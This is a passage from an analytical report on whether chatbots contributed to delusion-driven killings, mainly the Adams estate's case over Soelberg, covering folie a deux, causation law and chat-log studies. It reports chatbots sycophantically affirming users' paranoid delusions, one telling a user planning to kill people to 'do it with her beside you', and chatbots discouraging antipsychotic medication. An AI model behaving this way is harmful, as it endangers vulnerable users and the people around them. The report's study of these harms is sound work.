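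Relatives usually have no legal duty to control another adult or to report that he is ill, so a jury usually has no fault to assign them. They may still feel responsible, since they are often the first to notice a change. But they can act only on what they know, and Adams's estate says she did not know what ChatGPT was telling her son about her. OpenAI could in theory argue that she was careless to go on living with him. The Star and Garter also argued carelessness, and 5 per cent of the blame was put on the man it failed to protect. The argument would be risky before a jury, because Adams was an 83-year-old woman killed in her own home. Even a relative who did know might not have been able to help, because once a man's delusion includes his family, he may see their attempts to get him to a doctor as part of the plot.

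## Whether a chatbot can share or induce a delusion as a person can

Some relatives of a deluded man come to believe him, so they never try to get him to a doctor. Psychiatrists call this a shared delusion, or *folie à deux* (French for "madness of two"). The person who held the belief first is the primary, and the person who takes it on is the secondary. Psychiatrists and philosophers now disagree about whether a chatbot can fill either role. If it can, nearly 150 years of case reports might help explain how Soelberg came to fear his mother, and court decisions about deluded couples and siblings might help divide the blame.

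### The history of the diagnosis

The French psychiatrist Jules Baillarger reported the condition in 1860, and Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret named it folie à deux in 1877. According to *Folie a Deux*, a recent case report, Lasègue and Falret thought it required three things. A more active and intelligent person has to impose the belief on a more passive one. The two have to live closely together, with no outside influence. The belief also has to be fairly plausible and draw on hopes and fears they already have. For example, a wife is much more likely to accept that the neighbours are cheating the family than that her husband is made of glass.

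A person with a delusion can influence someone else strongly enough that they accept a claim they ought to know is false. StatPearls, an online medical reference, describes a man with erectile dysfunction whose wife had been deluded for years. She accused him of having a mistress who was stimulating him with drugs, and he eventually accepted the accusation.

In 1942 Alexander Gralnick reviewed 103 cases and sorted them into four types.

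| Type | What happens |
|---|---|
| *Folie imposée* (imposed) | A psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who was not psychotic, and who soon loses it once the two separate |
| *Folie simultanée* (simultaneous) | Two close and predisposed people develop the same psychosis at the same time |
| *Folie communiquée* (communicated) | The secondary resists for a long time, then takes on the delusion and keeps it even after separation |
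| *Folie induite* (induced) | Someone who is already psychotic takes on new delusions from another psychotic person |

The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, the DSM, first listed the condition in 1980 and later called it shared psychotic disorder. The fifth edition, published in 2013, dropped it as a separate diagnosis and kept it only as an example in a residual category. *Folie À Trois*, another case report, quotes that example as "delusional symptoms in the partner of an individual with delusional disorder". The World Health Organization's current classification, ICD-11, also dropped the separate category, which the previous version called induced delusional disorder. People still take on each other's delusions, but a psychiatrist today would normally diagnose a secondary with whatever disorder that person has.

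### What the case reviews found

Most of what psychiatrists know about shared delusion comes from two reviews of published cases. *Shared psychotic disorder* (Silveira and Seeman, 1995) covered reports from 1942 to 1993. About 90 per cent of the pairs were married couples, siblings, or a parent and child, and two-thirds were socially isolated. *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux* (Arnone, Patel and Tan, 2006) found 64 cases from the following 12 years and analysed the 42 that had enough detail. All but one of those pairs were family, including 22 couples and 10 pairs of sisters, and 27 pairs were isolated. Where the reports gave how long the person who acquired the delusion had been exposed to the other's psychosis, the average was about six years.

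These figures support Lasègue and Falret on closeness and isolation, but less strongly than they seem to. Many people live alone with a deluded husband or wife for years without sharing the delusion, and nobody publishes case reports about them. The reviews cover only pairs who came to psychiatrists' attention, so they can't show how likely a delusion is to spread.

The evidence for an imbalance of influence is weaker. Only five of the 42 reports described the secondary as passive. *Shared Psychotic Disorder with Sexual Delusions* notes that it can be difficult to tell the primary from the secondary, and that they sometimes swap roles. *Shared Delusion* points out that the person with the stronger personality does not always develop the delusion first, since a child can pass a delusion to a parent.

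The reviews also give reason to doubt that secondaries were healthy before the primary influenced them. Twelve of the 42 secondaries in the later review had another psychiatric diagnosis, and six of those had schizophrenia. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with the primary may only determine *when* a susceptible person becomes ill. Silveira and Seeman also concluded that secondaries were probably predisposed. Shared genes could explain some of this in sisters, but not in married couples.

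According to the traditional account, the secondary recovers once the two people are separated. Doctors relied on separation alone for only eight of the 42 secondaries and gave most of the others medication. Arnone and colleagues take this as evidence that separation is often not enough. They may be right, but some of the secondaries who took medication might have recovered without it.

### Violence by people who shared a delusion

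In May 2008 Sabina Eriksson was travelling through England by coach with her twin sister, Ursula, when they got off at a motorway service station and ran into the traffic. A car knocked Sabina unconscious, and when she came round she punched a police officer who was trying to stop her from running back. A court sentenced her to one day in custody, which she had already served, and released her. Glenn Hollinshead met her in the street and offered her a bed for the night. The next evening she stabbed him to death in his house, while Ursula was in hospital.

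Eriksson pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility, and the prosecution accepted the plea. RTÉ's *Woman jailed for UK stabbing* reported that psychiatrists gave the court two possible diagnoses. One was induced delusional disorder, which would make her the secondary and Ursula the primary. The other was acute polymorphic disorder, a psychosis that can start suddenly without another person's influence. The judge, Mr Justice Saunders, did not have to choose between them. He found her culpability low because her delusions had "dictated her behaviour", and sentenced her to five years in prison. Crime+Investigation reported that she had recovered by then, which limited his options.

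Nobody charged Ursula over the killing. Hollinshead's brother blamed the system that had released Sabina rather than Sabina herself. If Sabina was the secondary, several days away from the primary had not yet ended her delusion when she killed Hollinshead.

A case in South Carolina fits the traditional account of separation much better. *Shared Psychotic Disorder and Criminal Responsibility* (Joshi, Frierson and Gunter, 2006) describes three sisters in their early twenties who cut themselves off from their family and spent hours praying together. After three days without sleep, the youngest became convinced that God wanted her to have a particular house. They drove there and broke the windows. The two older sisters attacked a police officer, screaming "Kill him", while the youngest climbed in and assaulted a resident. The local jail then put all three in the same cell. Two days later they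 attacked the staff, and 15 officers needed two hours to restrain them.

The youngest, who had schizophrenia, improved on antipsychotic medication, while the other two lost their delusions without medication once they were apart. A judge sitting without a jury found all three not guilty by reason of insanity because none had recognised that her actions were morally wrong. The court treated the primary and the secondaries alike, though it also ordered them to live apart.

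The father of a young man named Ryan led a small cult on a remote farm and claimed to speak for God. On his father's orders, Ryan helped to torture and kill another member. *Folie à Deux and the Courts* (Newman and Harbit, 2010) recounts that at Ryan's trial in Nebraska, a defence expert blamed *folie à deux*, while the state's expert thought Ryan had no mental illness and had enjoyed the cruelty. The jury convicted him and he received a life sentence. His father, tried separately, was sentenced to death.

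Newman and Harbit think the difficult legal question is whether taking on another person's delusion is enough to count as a mental disease. Someone who believes what his father tells him may just be suggestible. They found only two American cases in which a verdict recognising mental illness rested on the diagnosis. One involved the South Carolina sisters, and the other an Illinois couple who had sent judges threatening letters on God's behalf and were still convicted, as "guilty but mentally ill". The argument failed for Windle in England in 1952 because he knew that killing his wife was illegal.

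### A feedback loop between user and chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for extending the idea to chatbots. It argues that the danger comes from how the chatbot's tendencies combine with the user's. *Nature Mental Health* published a peer-reviewed version in March 2026.

A worried user mentions a suspicion, and the chatbot agrees, partly because it is sycophantic and partly because it adapts to the role the conversation seems to call for. The user takes the reply as independent confirmation from a knowledgeable source and becomes more certain. His next message is more suspicious, and so is the chatbot's next reply, because its replies depend on the whole conversation. He may also grow attached to the chatbot and see less of the people who would disagree with him. The authors expect the risk to be greater for people with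 psychosis, who tend to reach firm conclusions on little evidence. Two of the authors, who work in British mental health clinics, report similar patterns in patients with emerging psychosis and mania.

To test the loop, the researchers had copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, talk to each other. One copy played an office worker whose colleagues had gone to lunch without inviting them, and the researchers varied how paranoid this character was. Another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. They ran 300 conversations of ten turns each, ten for every pairing. A separate copy of the model then rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10.

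The researchers found that paranoia in one speaker's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message, after accounting for the pairing, the stage of the conversation and the speaker's own earlier paranoia, and this held in both directions. The coefficient was 0.374 from chatbot to user and 0.450 from user to chatbot, where zero would mean no relationship.

The second number is better evidence than the first. The experiment used a real chatbot, although the researchers had assigned it a personality. The user was a language model pretending to be a person, and a model that readily goes along with what it reads may be much easier to influence than a person. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations provide little evidence about how people think. Ten turns about a missed lunch are also very different from Soelberg's months of conversation, and GPT-4o-mini is now several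 generations old. The experiment shows that a chatbot can adopt a user's paranoia and express it back to them, but not that a real user would become more paranoid as a result.

### Which of them is the primary

A human primary believes the delusion. Whether a chatbot believes anything is disputed, and Dohnány and colleagues do not claim that it does. When they write about a chatbot's beliefs, they mean that it can play a character who has them.

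Even someone who thinks chatbots have beliefs should hesitate to say that they have delusions. A person with a delusion holds on to it when other people argue, but chatbots tend to back down too easily when a user objects. If Soelberg had written that he had been wrong about the printer, ChatGPT would probably have agreed with that too. Sarai was also inconsistent, telling Chail that it was a robot and, a day later, that their love was real.

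The user also supplied most of the delusion's content. Soelberg, not the chatbot, brought up the printer, the air vents and the receipt. Dohnány and colleagues themselves describe a "single-person echo chamber", in which a user's own interpretations come back to him distorted and more persuasive. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) write that a digital *folie à deux* may be the closest comparison in existing psychiatry, but they doubt that it captures everything a chatbot does to a person's beliefs. They also stress that nobody has yet established that chatbots cause psychosis.

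This objection suggests that the comparison reverses the roles. Soelberg was unstable long before he used ChatGPT, and he seems to have had many of the suspicions first, so he looks like the primary. ChatGPT resembles the secondary in *folie imposée*, who goes along with a stronger partner and drops the belief when that partner leaves. Lasègue and Falret also described secondaries who elaborate on the delusions they adopt. ChatGPT did this when it treated Adams's anger about the printer as a sign that she was protecting a surveillance asset.

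But the objection goes too far if it implies that the user supplied everything. Soelberg may have been suspicious of the receipt, but ChatGPT claimed to find references to his mother and a demon in it. Gemini allegedly convinced Gavalas that it was conscious and in love with him, then gave him a mission. If so, its role was much closer to that of a primary. *Folie induite* may be the best match in Gralnick's list for a user who was already psychotic. It covers a psychotic person who takes on new delusions from someone else, although that other person is supposed to be psychotic too.

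The conditions of 1877 also fit unevenly. Closeness is easy to find, since Whittemore allegedly spent up to 14 hours a day on ChatGPT. Isolation is harder to judge, because Soelberg had dropped a friend who doubted him but still lived with his mother. The imbalance of influence is also hard to judge, because a user may treat the chatbot as an authority but can rewrite its instructions or start a new conversation if he dislikes an answer.

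The biggest difference between a chatbot and a human partner may be how plausible a delusion has to be for them to support it. A delusion has to be fairly believable to spread from one person to another, because the second person has to be convinced. A relative might have accepted that someone was tapping Soelberg's phone and still refused to see a demon in a restaurant receipt. A chatbot doesn't need to be convinced, so a delusion can become stranger without losing its only other supporter.

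Separation is also harder to interpret with a chatbot. The two older sisters in South Carolina recovered without medication, which was fairly good evidence that the youngest had been keeping their delusions going. A chatbot user who goes into hospital may lose his phone and start antipsychotics on the same day, and if he gets better, his doctors will not know which change helped. A user who recovered after giving up the chatbot and changing nothing else would be better evidence for the analogy, although he might have stopped using it because he was already getting better.

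### A delusion spread across person and chatbot

In *Hallucinating with AI*, the philosopher Lucy Osler (2025) avoids having to decide who gave the delusion to whom. Osler starts from distributed cognition, the theory that some thinking takes place partly in objects and other people. The standard example, from the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, is Otto, a fictional man with Alzheimer's disease. Otto writes a museum's address in a notebook he always carries, and looks it up when he wants to go there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of his memory. People can play a similar part, as when a long-married couple piece together memories of an old holiday that neither could describe alone.

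Osler argues that a delusion can develop in the same way, taking shape in the exchange between user and chatbot rather than passing from one to the other. A tool becomes more a part of someone's thinking the more they use and trust it and the more closely it is tailored to them. By that measure, ChatGPT was deeply involved in Soelberg's thinking, since he used it constantly, gave it a name and appears to have had it store details about him.

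Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot can also reassure its user that a belief is true. When a husband and wife agree about their holiday, each reassures the other that it really happened that way, and Osler thinks a chatbot can act as both the notebook and the spouse. When Chail said he was an assassin, Sarai told him that it was "impressed". This gave him a record of his story and what felt like another person's acceptance of it. Osler's account doesn't require Sarai to have believed anything, so the main objection to *folie à deux* doesn't apply to it.

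The weakness of Osler's account is that it covers so much. Osler deliberately includes ordinary false beliefs and distorted memories as well as clinical delusions, and a paranoid man's diary of his suspicions would presumably count too. The account also applies equally to a user who would have been just as deluded without the chatbot and to one who would have stayed well. Assigning responsibility requires telling those two users apart, and chat logs are likely to be more useful for that than a theory of where the delusion is.

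In a later paper, *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) doubt that these cases amount to a new kind of illness. People had persecutory, messianic and romantic delusions long before chatbots. They suggest that "existential drift" may be new. In this state, a user's world becomes more and more private, but he still feels that he shares a world with someone because the chatbot answers as a person would. This is an important difference from a human *folie à deux*. Any of the three South Carolina sisters might have begun to doubt their false belief about the house. Soelberg had no human partner in his delusion, so if he had recovered, nobody else would still have believed it.

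### What each reading implies for blame

Even if the analogy were perfect and ChatGPT had been the primary, this would do little to make it culpable, because a human primary is usually ill and often has an excuse. In South Carolina, the sister who started the delusion was acquitted along with the other two, and in England nobody charged Ursula Eriksson. Ryan's father is an exception. He was sentenced to death, but the court had not accepted that he was insane.

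The person who induces a delusion, called the primary, is easiest to blame when he doesn't believe it himself. Tom's hypothetical cousin, who rigged the chatbot so that Tom would kill his aunt, was a murderer, and no psychiatrist would call that *folie à deux*. A chatbot doesn't believe the delusion either, but it has no plan to get anyone killed. People who want to hold ChatGPT responsible sometimes cite shared delusion, but the human comparison that would support their case is manipulation.

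The analogy could help the user more. If he was the secondary, his lawyers could argue, as Eriksson's did, that he was not himself when he killed. But he would still have to meet the ordinary test for insanity or diminished responsibility, and a jury might decide, as the one in Nebraska did, that he had understood what he was doing. The DSM's wording would not help him much because it refers to the partner of an *individual* with a delusional disorder, so a psychiatrist would have to find that he had a disorder of his own.

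Even if the user was the primary and the chatbot only echoed him, someone else may still be to blame. Suppose that Tom, who thinks his aunt is poisoning him, pays an agency for someone to talk to. The companion it sends doesn't believe him, but the agency has told her never to contradict a client, so every evening she agrees with him. She has neither caused Tom's delusion nor come to share it. Most people would still think that the agency had done something wrong, and more so if it knew that some of its clients were psychotic. The Adams estate alleges something similar, that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT not to challenge false premises. The chatbot's lack of belief does not clear the company, because the companion would have been excused by sincerely sharing Tom's delusion but is not excused by following a policy of agreeing with him.

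Osler's reading spreads the delusion across the user and the chatbot, but it doesn't spread the blame in the same way. Courts judge a defendant's mind, so a judge who accepted that part of Soelberg's delusion was in ChatGPT would still have had to ask what Soelberg understood. A tool also doesn't deserve blame just because it is part of someone's thinking. Nobody would blame Otto's notebook for containing the wrong address. But if a shop sold him a notebook that rewrote its entries to match his hopes or fears, people would ask whether the shop knew.

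## Whether the chatbot caused the violence

To win, Suzanne Adams's estate has to prove that ChatGPT helped to cause her death, but not that ChatGPT shared her son's delusion. In California the test is whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction, defines this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that was more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause, but conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

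Under a companion instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), a negligent defendant cannot avoid responsibility just because another person or condition was also a substantial factor. Soelberg's drinking and illness therefore don't clear OpenAI by themselves, although his decision to kill may matter as an intervening act. *CALCRIM No. 240. Causation* (2006) gives jurors in criminal trials a similar definition of a substantial factor, but they need much stronger proof.

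California judges used to instruct jurors to decide whether negligence was a "proximate cause" of the harm. In *Mitchell v. Gonzales*, a case about a 12-year-old boy who drowned in a lake, the jury found the defendants negligent but decided that their negligence was not a proximate cause of his death. The state's Supreme Court rejected the wording in 1991, partly because jurors could take "proximate" to mean nearest in time or place. Jurors who read it that way would rarely count months of conversation with a chatbot as a cause of a killing.

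The estate's complaint is that ChatGPT endorsed Soelberg's suspicions, so the jury has to consider what would have happened if ChatGPT had not endorsed them, rather than if it had not existed. A chatbot that simply contradicted him might not have saved his mother, because, as *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out, arguing with a delusion often fails. He had already dropped a friend who doubted him. He had also posted videos comparing several chatbots, so he could have switched to a more agreeable one.

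There is an exception when each of two causes would have been enough alone, like the bullets of Zimmerman's two assassins. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter written for judges, gives the standard legal example of two fires that together burn down a house. The exception probably won't help the estate, because it is hard to believe that ChatGPT would have led Soelberg to kill if he had been well, though his illness might have led him to it without ChatGPT.

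The estate also has to prove both that ChatGPT created or strengthened the delusion and that the delusion led to the killing. A juror who thinks each claim is 70 per cent likely, and treats them as independent, should put the probability of both at 49 per cent and find for OpenAI.

### Doubling the risk

Courts have faced a similar problem with chemicals and medicines. Some people who work with a toxic substance develop cancer, but so do some people who have never been near it, and a doctor often can't tell from the tumour what caused it. Judges sometimes borrow a formula from epidemiology, the study of disease in populations:

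probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

Relative risk (RR) is the risk among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. If 10 in every 100,000 unexposed people and 30 in every 100,000 exposed people develop a disease, the RR is 3. About 10 of those 30 would have become ill anyway, so the exposure accounts for the other 20, and the chance that it caused any one exposed person's illness is 20 in 30.

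| Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 67% |
| 5 | 80% |

A civil plaintiff has to show that causation is more likely than not, so on this approach the relative risk must be above 2. *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a lawyer's collection of rulings, lists several American decisions that use this threshold. In one of them, from 2001, a federal court in New York excluded expert evidence against the manufacturer Baxter Healthcare. English judges have been more cautious. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court refused to apply the test to a cancer linked to asbestos, and some justices doubted that statistics alone could prove what had happened to one person.

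No estimate appears to exist of how much a chatbot changes the risk of violence by affirming a user's delusions. To calculate one, researchers would need to know how often people become violent when a chatbot affirms their delusions, and how often similar people do when no chatbot has.

Counting news stories about killings by deluded chatbot users cannot show whether chatbots cause violence, because a few such killings would not be surprising among so many users. According to Shah and Morrin, OpenAI's figures suggest that about 560,000 of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. The psychiatrists Olav Nielssen and Matthew Large estimated in 2010 that about 1 in 9,000 people who have had treatment for psychosis kill someone each year. If only a tenth of those 560,000 users had a psychotic illness, and they killed at that rate, there would be about six killings a year even if ChatGPT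 had no effect on anyone. This calculation is very rough.

Even a measured RR could mislead. In a hypothetical study that Green and colleagues describe, drinkers are twice as likely as non-drinkers to develop the lung disease emphysema. The difference disappears when the researchers look at smokers and non-smokers separately, because drinkers are more likely to smoke. Smoking is a confounder. Someone who compared heavy chatbot users with everyone else could make the same mistake, because people who talk to a chatbot all night may also be sleepless, lonely or taking drugs.

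The formula can also understate the harm chatbots cause, because they may prevent some attacks and cause others. Sarai, for example, apparently helped to stop Chail's attack at Windsor. If chatbots prevented as many attacks as they caused, the RR would be 1 and the formula would put the probability of causation at zero, even though some of the victims would have lived without the chatbots. The formula can also miss killings that a chatbot brings forward. If Soelberg would have killed his mother two years later anyway, a long study might count no extra death, but she would still have lost two years of her life.

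### Case reports

There is no estimate of the relative risk, and much of the medical evidence comes from doctors' accounts of individual patients. These accounts can show that an effect is possible, but not how often it happens or how the patient would have fared without the chatbot.

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. After 36 hours of too little sleep while on call, she started using GPT-4o. She asked it whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her to find. ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but also told her that tools for "digital resurrection" were emerging and that she was not crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, believing she could communicate with him.

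Ms A had other risk factors. She was taking a prescribed stimulant, had a history of depression and anxiety, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her delusions returned three months later, largely without ChatGPT's encouragement. Her psychiatrist had stopped her antipsychotic medication and restarted the stimulant, and she had slept badly while travelling. ChatGPT had meanwhile moved to GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate".

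Pierre and colleagues accept that this second episode supports the view that chatbots are "more coincidental than causal". Based on her earlier logs, they still think ChatGPT helped form the original delusion. Both could be true, because a first episode may leave someone more vulnerable to a second, and she was still using ChatGPT heavily.

The man whom Shah and Morrin treated had taken magic mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, and then slept about five hours in six nights. His doctors think the drugs were the more likely cause and call any contribution from ChatGPT speculative. But he refused an antipsychotic in the emergency department, partly because of advice from the chatbot.

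*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) reports a similar problem in a 19-year-old whose psychosis barely improved after six weeks on tablets. According to a summary in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026), his chatbot had told him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him not to take the tablets. He improved after his doctors switched him to long-acting injections, but they also helped him use the chatbot less and see more people.

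These two cases suggest that a chatbot could contribute to violence without creating a delusion, by keeping an ill person away from treatment. Patients who stop taking their medication are more likely to become violent. The Adams estate alleges that ChatGPT never suggested that Soelberg see a mental health professional, which would fit this argument, but the estate would have to show that he might have listened.

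*First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Klaus Munkholm and Østergaard, 2026) describes a patient with none of these complications, a student in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness, no drug use and no sign of physical disease. He began using ChatGPT intensely for his master's thesis and gradually turned to it for personal advice. Over eight weeks he became severely manic. He believed that he belonged to an international resistance movement and had found a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently supported these beliefs. Seven months after he left hospital, he had no symptoms and was working full time.

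This case is better evidence than the others that a chatbot can help make a healthy person psychotic. But bipolar disorder often begins at about that age in people who have never been ill, and someone becoming manic may well start working and talking at all hours. As far as these reports show, none of the four patients attacked anyone.

A collection of such cases is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Abesadze and colleagues refer to 35 clinical cases, but several of these are opinion articles or reviews, one is a survey of Chinese students, and another covers 38 patients in Danish psychiatric services. The 35 also include a 56-year-old man with paranoid delusions, a history of harmful drinking and an earlier suicide attempt, whose chatbot supported his beliefs before a murder-suicide. He is almost certainly Soelberg, so a lawyer who cited the review to support the Adams estate would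 be relying partly on accounts of the same killing. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis".

### Hospital records

Hospital records give a better idea of how common such cases are. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. It found 28 patients (0.013 per cent) whose notes described chatbot use that had made their psychosis worse. This was a first psychotic episode for 17 of the 28 (61 per cent), compared with 3 of 17 psychotic patients who had used AI for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes.

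The 61 per cent classed as "first episode" are patients whose notes mentioned the chatbot when they first came to psychiatric services with psychotic symptoms. Those symptoms could have started well before then, so the figure is not the share of cases that chatbots caused. Most of the 28 already had a history of mental health care, including 25 who had taken psychiatric medication and 16 who had been in a psychiatric hospital. When judging the chatbot's role, Bergson and colleagues put only 3 of the 28 in the category for new symptoms in a previously healthy person and 18 in the category for symptoms that the chatbot had made worse.

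The difference between the groups may also come from how doctors take notes. A psychiatrist meeting a psychotic patient for the first time asks many questions about recent weeks, so may be more likely to hear about a chatbot and write it down. Of the 28 cases, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The model's sycophancy could explain the timing, but so could growth in ChatGPT's use and in doctors' awareness of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say their study cannot establish causation.

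They did not report on violence, but the high number of first episodes could still be important. Nielssen and Large estimated that about 1 in 630 people with a first episode of psychosis kill someone before they get treatment, a much higher rate than the annual rate after treatment. If chatbots do most of their harm early in an illness, that harm occurs when the danger to other people is greatest.

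### What the chat logs show

Medical notes rarely record what a chatbot wrote. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chatbot conversations of 19 users. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. The users or their relatives had reported that the chats caused psychological harm. A language model labelled the messages, and the researchers then checked all 133 that it had marked as expressing violent thoughts, agreeing with the label on 82.

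According to the paper's chart, the chatbots discouraged violence in about 17 per cent of cases after those 82 messages and encouraged it in a third. The main text gives 17 per cent for encouragement, probably by mistake, since that is the chart's figure for discouragement and the introduction also gives a third for encouragement. One user believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend, and wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first. It told him that if he still wanted to burn them after that, he should "do it with her beside you".

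That reply would be strong evidence against the chatbot's design, but much weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the violence. Moore and colleagues did not compare what users did after encouraging and discouraging replies, and the 82 messages came from at most 19 people. They recruited people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them and excluded logs that showed no delusions, so they had no healthy or unharmed users for comparison. Jared Moore was rightly cautious when he told Dupré (2026), in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns*, that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" these spirals.

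Mehta and colleagues tried to work out who was influencing whom. Their logs also came from 19 people, apparently the same ones, so their results are not independent confirmation. They tested whether a chatbot's delusional messages helped to predict the user's later ones, beyond what the user's own earlier messages already predicted. Statisticians call this kind of prediction Granger causality, but one thing can predict another without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm.

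In their model, each delusional message makes further delusional messages from both the user and the chatbot more likely, and this effect fades with every turn. The researchers fitted the model to the logs with and without the chatbot's influence on the user, and including it improved the fit by far more than chance would explain. The table shows how long each kind of influence took to halve and its average effect on the odds that a message was delusional (converted here from the log-odds in the paper).

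| Influence | Turns until it halved | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.46 | 1.3 times |
| Chatbot on user | 0.81 | 1.5 times |
| User on own later messages | 2.40 | 1.5 times |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.52 | 3.0 times |

A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot at first, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's influence on the user lasted longer and was, on average, about as large as the user's influence on himself. The chatbot influenced itself most, tending to keep endorsing delusions once it had started.

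If these estimates are right, the chatbots did more than echo their users. But a third factor could produce the same pattern. Suppose Soelberg became more frightened one evening and started a conversation about the printer. He and ChatGPT would both write more delusional messages for the next hour, and some of his might follow ChatGPT's without being caused by them. Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors like this can distort their estimates. They also acknowledge that ruling these factors out would require an experiment that deliberately fed people's delusions, which would be unethical.

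The labelling may also have inflated the result. The language model that labelled each message was also given the three messages before it, so a delusional reply from the chatbot could have made an ambiguous answer from the user look delusional. The study did not measure how firmly users believed what they wrote, or whether the conversations made them more dangerous. It is useful evidence for the Adams estate's claim that the chatbot reinforced the delusion, but not for its claim that this led to the violence.

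### What predicts violence in psychosis

In the 29 Quebec decisions that Hudon and Pagé studied, judges and tribunals deciding whether a psychotic person was dangerous rarely treated AI as a main reason for violence, even when the person's delusion revolved around it. They relied on continuing symptoms, refusal of treatment, alcohol and drug use, earlier violence, unstable living conditions and poor insight (not recognising that one is ill).

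Hudon and Pagé found no significant link between violence and how central AI was to a delusion, but they had so few cases that this is weak evidence of no link. Their odds ratio was 2.91, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.63 to 13.45, so the data are compatible with anything from AI-centred delusions reducing the odds of violence by about a third to raising them thirteenfold. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table counts 17 people who refused treatment or did not keep to it, while another counts 13.

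The formula for probability of causation needs a relative risk, which an odds ratio exaggerates when the outcome is common. Violence was very common in these cases, with 80 per cent of the AI-centred group and 57 per cent of the others having been violent. The relative risk is only 1.4, which gives a probability of causation of 29 per cent. A careless expert could use the odds ratio of 2.91 instead and get 66 per cent, which would satisfy a civil court.

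A jury could learn nothing about ChatGPT from either number, because Hudon and Pagé studied AI as a theme of delusions, not chatbots that affirmed them. A man who thinks an AI is controlling his body may never have used a chatbot. But Soelberg's suspicions about his mother were about poison and surveillance, so a researcher might have classed AI as a minor theme even though ChatGPT was endorsing those suspicions.

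Research on psychosis and violence is older and much more extensive. In 2009, Seena Fazel and colleagues combined earlier studies and found that people with schizophrenia and related illnesses had about twice the general population's odds of violence if they did not misuse drink or drugs, and about nine times the odds if they did. Hudon and Pagé also cite evidence that a criminal history and missed medication predict violence. Some kinds of persecutory belief do too, especially when the person is frightened or angry, but the effect is modest.

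Soelberg had several of these risk factors, including alcoholism and a history of threats, before he used ChatGPT. OpenAI can argue that he was already dangerous, and that a psychiatrist could have recognised this without seeing his chats. The estate can answer that he had lived with his mother for about seven years, had many of the same problems during that time, and had not killed her. Long-standing risk factors don't explain why he killed her when he did.

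That answer is reasonable, but other things in Soelberg's life also changed that year. Police had arrested him again, his mother wanted him to leave, and his illness may have been getting worse on its own. Comparing him with his earlier self rules out differences in upbringing and genes, but it doesn't rule out the effects of these other changes.

A chatbot could contribute to violence through the usual risk factors, so their presence does not necessarily rule it out as a cause. Someone who talks to ChatGPT until dawn loses sleep, and someone it has reassured about his sanity may see no reason to visit a doctor. If a chatbot made a user stop his medication, the chatbot and the missed medication would both be causes of what followed. But drinking can make a man both more violent and more likely to spend his nights talking to a chatbot, in which case the chatbot might have made no difference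 to the violence.

### Whether illness drives heavy use

Whittemore's 14 hours a day on ChatGPT could equally have been a cause of his psychosis or a symptom of it. People who are becoming manic sleep less, talk more and start ambitious projects, and a chatbot is available all night. Paranoid people may prefer a chatbot to friends they no longer trust. Doctors would then find heavy chatbot use in the weeks before many psychotic episodes even if chatbots were harmless.

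The order of events can help separate these explanations. The patient whom Shah and Morrin treated took the drugs first and then began the long conversations about his spiritual awakening. Ms A was short of sleep before she opened ChatGPT. The Danish student had an ordinary reason to start using it. That makes it less likely that he turned to it because he was already ill, though illness could still explain why he used it more and more.

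Soelberg told his schoolfriend that he had a connection to the divine some months before the increasingly delusional conversations of May 2025, so the religious belief may have been well established by then. It is less clear whether his suspicions about his mother also came before those conversations, because the published evidence for them comes mostly from the chats themselves.

When a user recovers after giving up a chatbot, other changes may explain the recovery. Shah and Morrin's patient improved while his hospital care plan included a "no ChatGPT" rule, but he had also stopped taking drugs, started an antipsychotic and caught up on his sleep. He continued to improve after coming off the antipsychotic, so the medication was probably not the whole explanation. The end of his drug use remains a good explanation, and his doctors prefer it.

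Illness and chatbot use could also reinforce each other, as Dohnány and colleagues describe. If so, the illness coming first would not clear the company, because legal causation depends on what would have happened without the company's conduct. But the estate would have to show that his illness would have been milder with a safer chatbot, and nobody has good data on that.

### Proving causation in a single case

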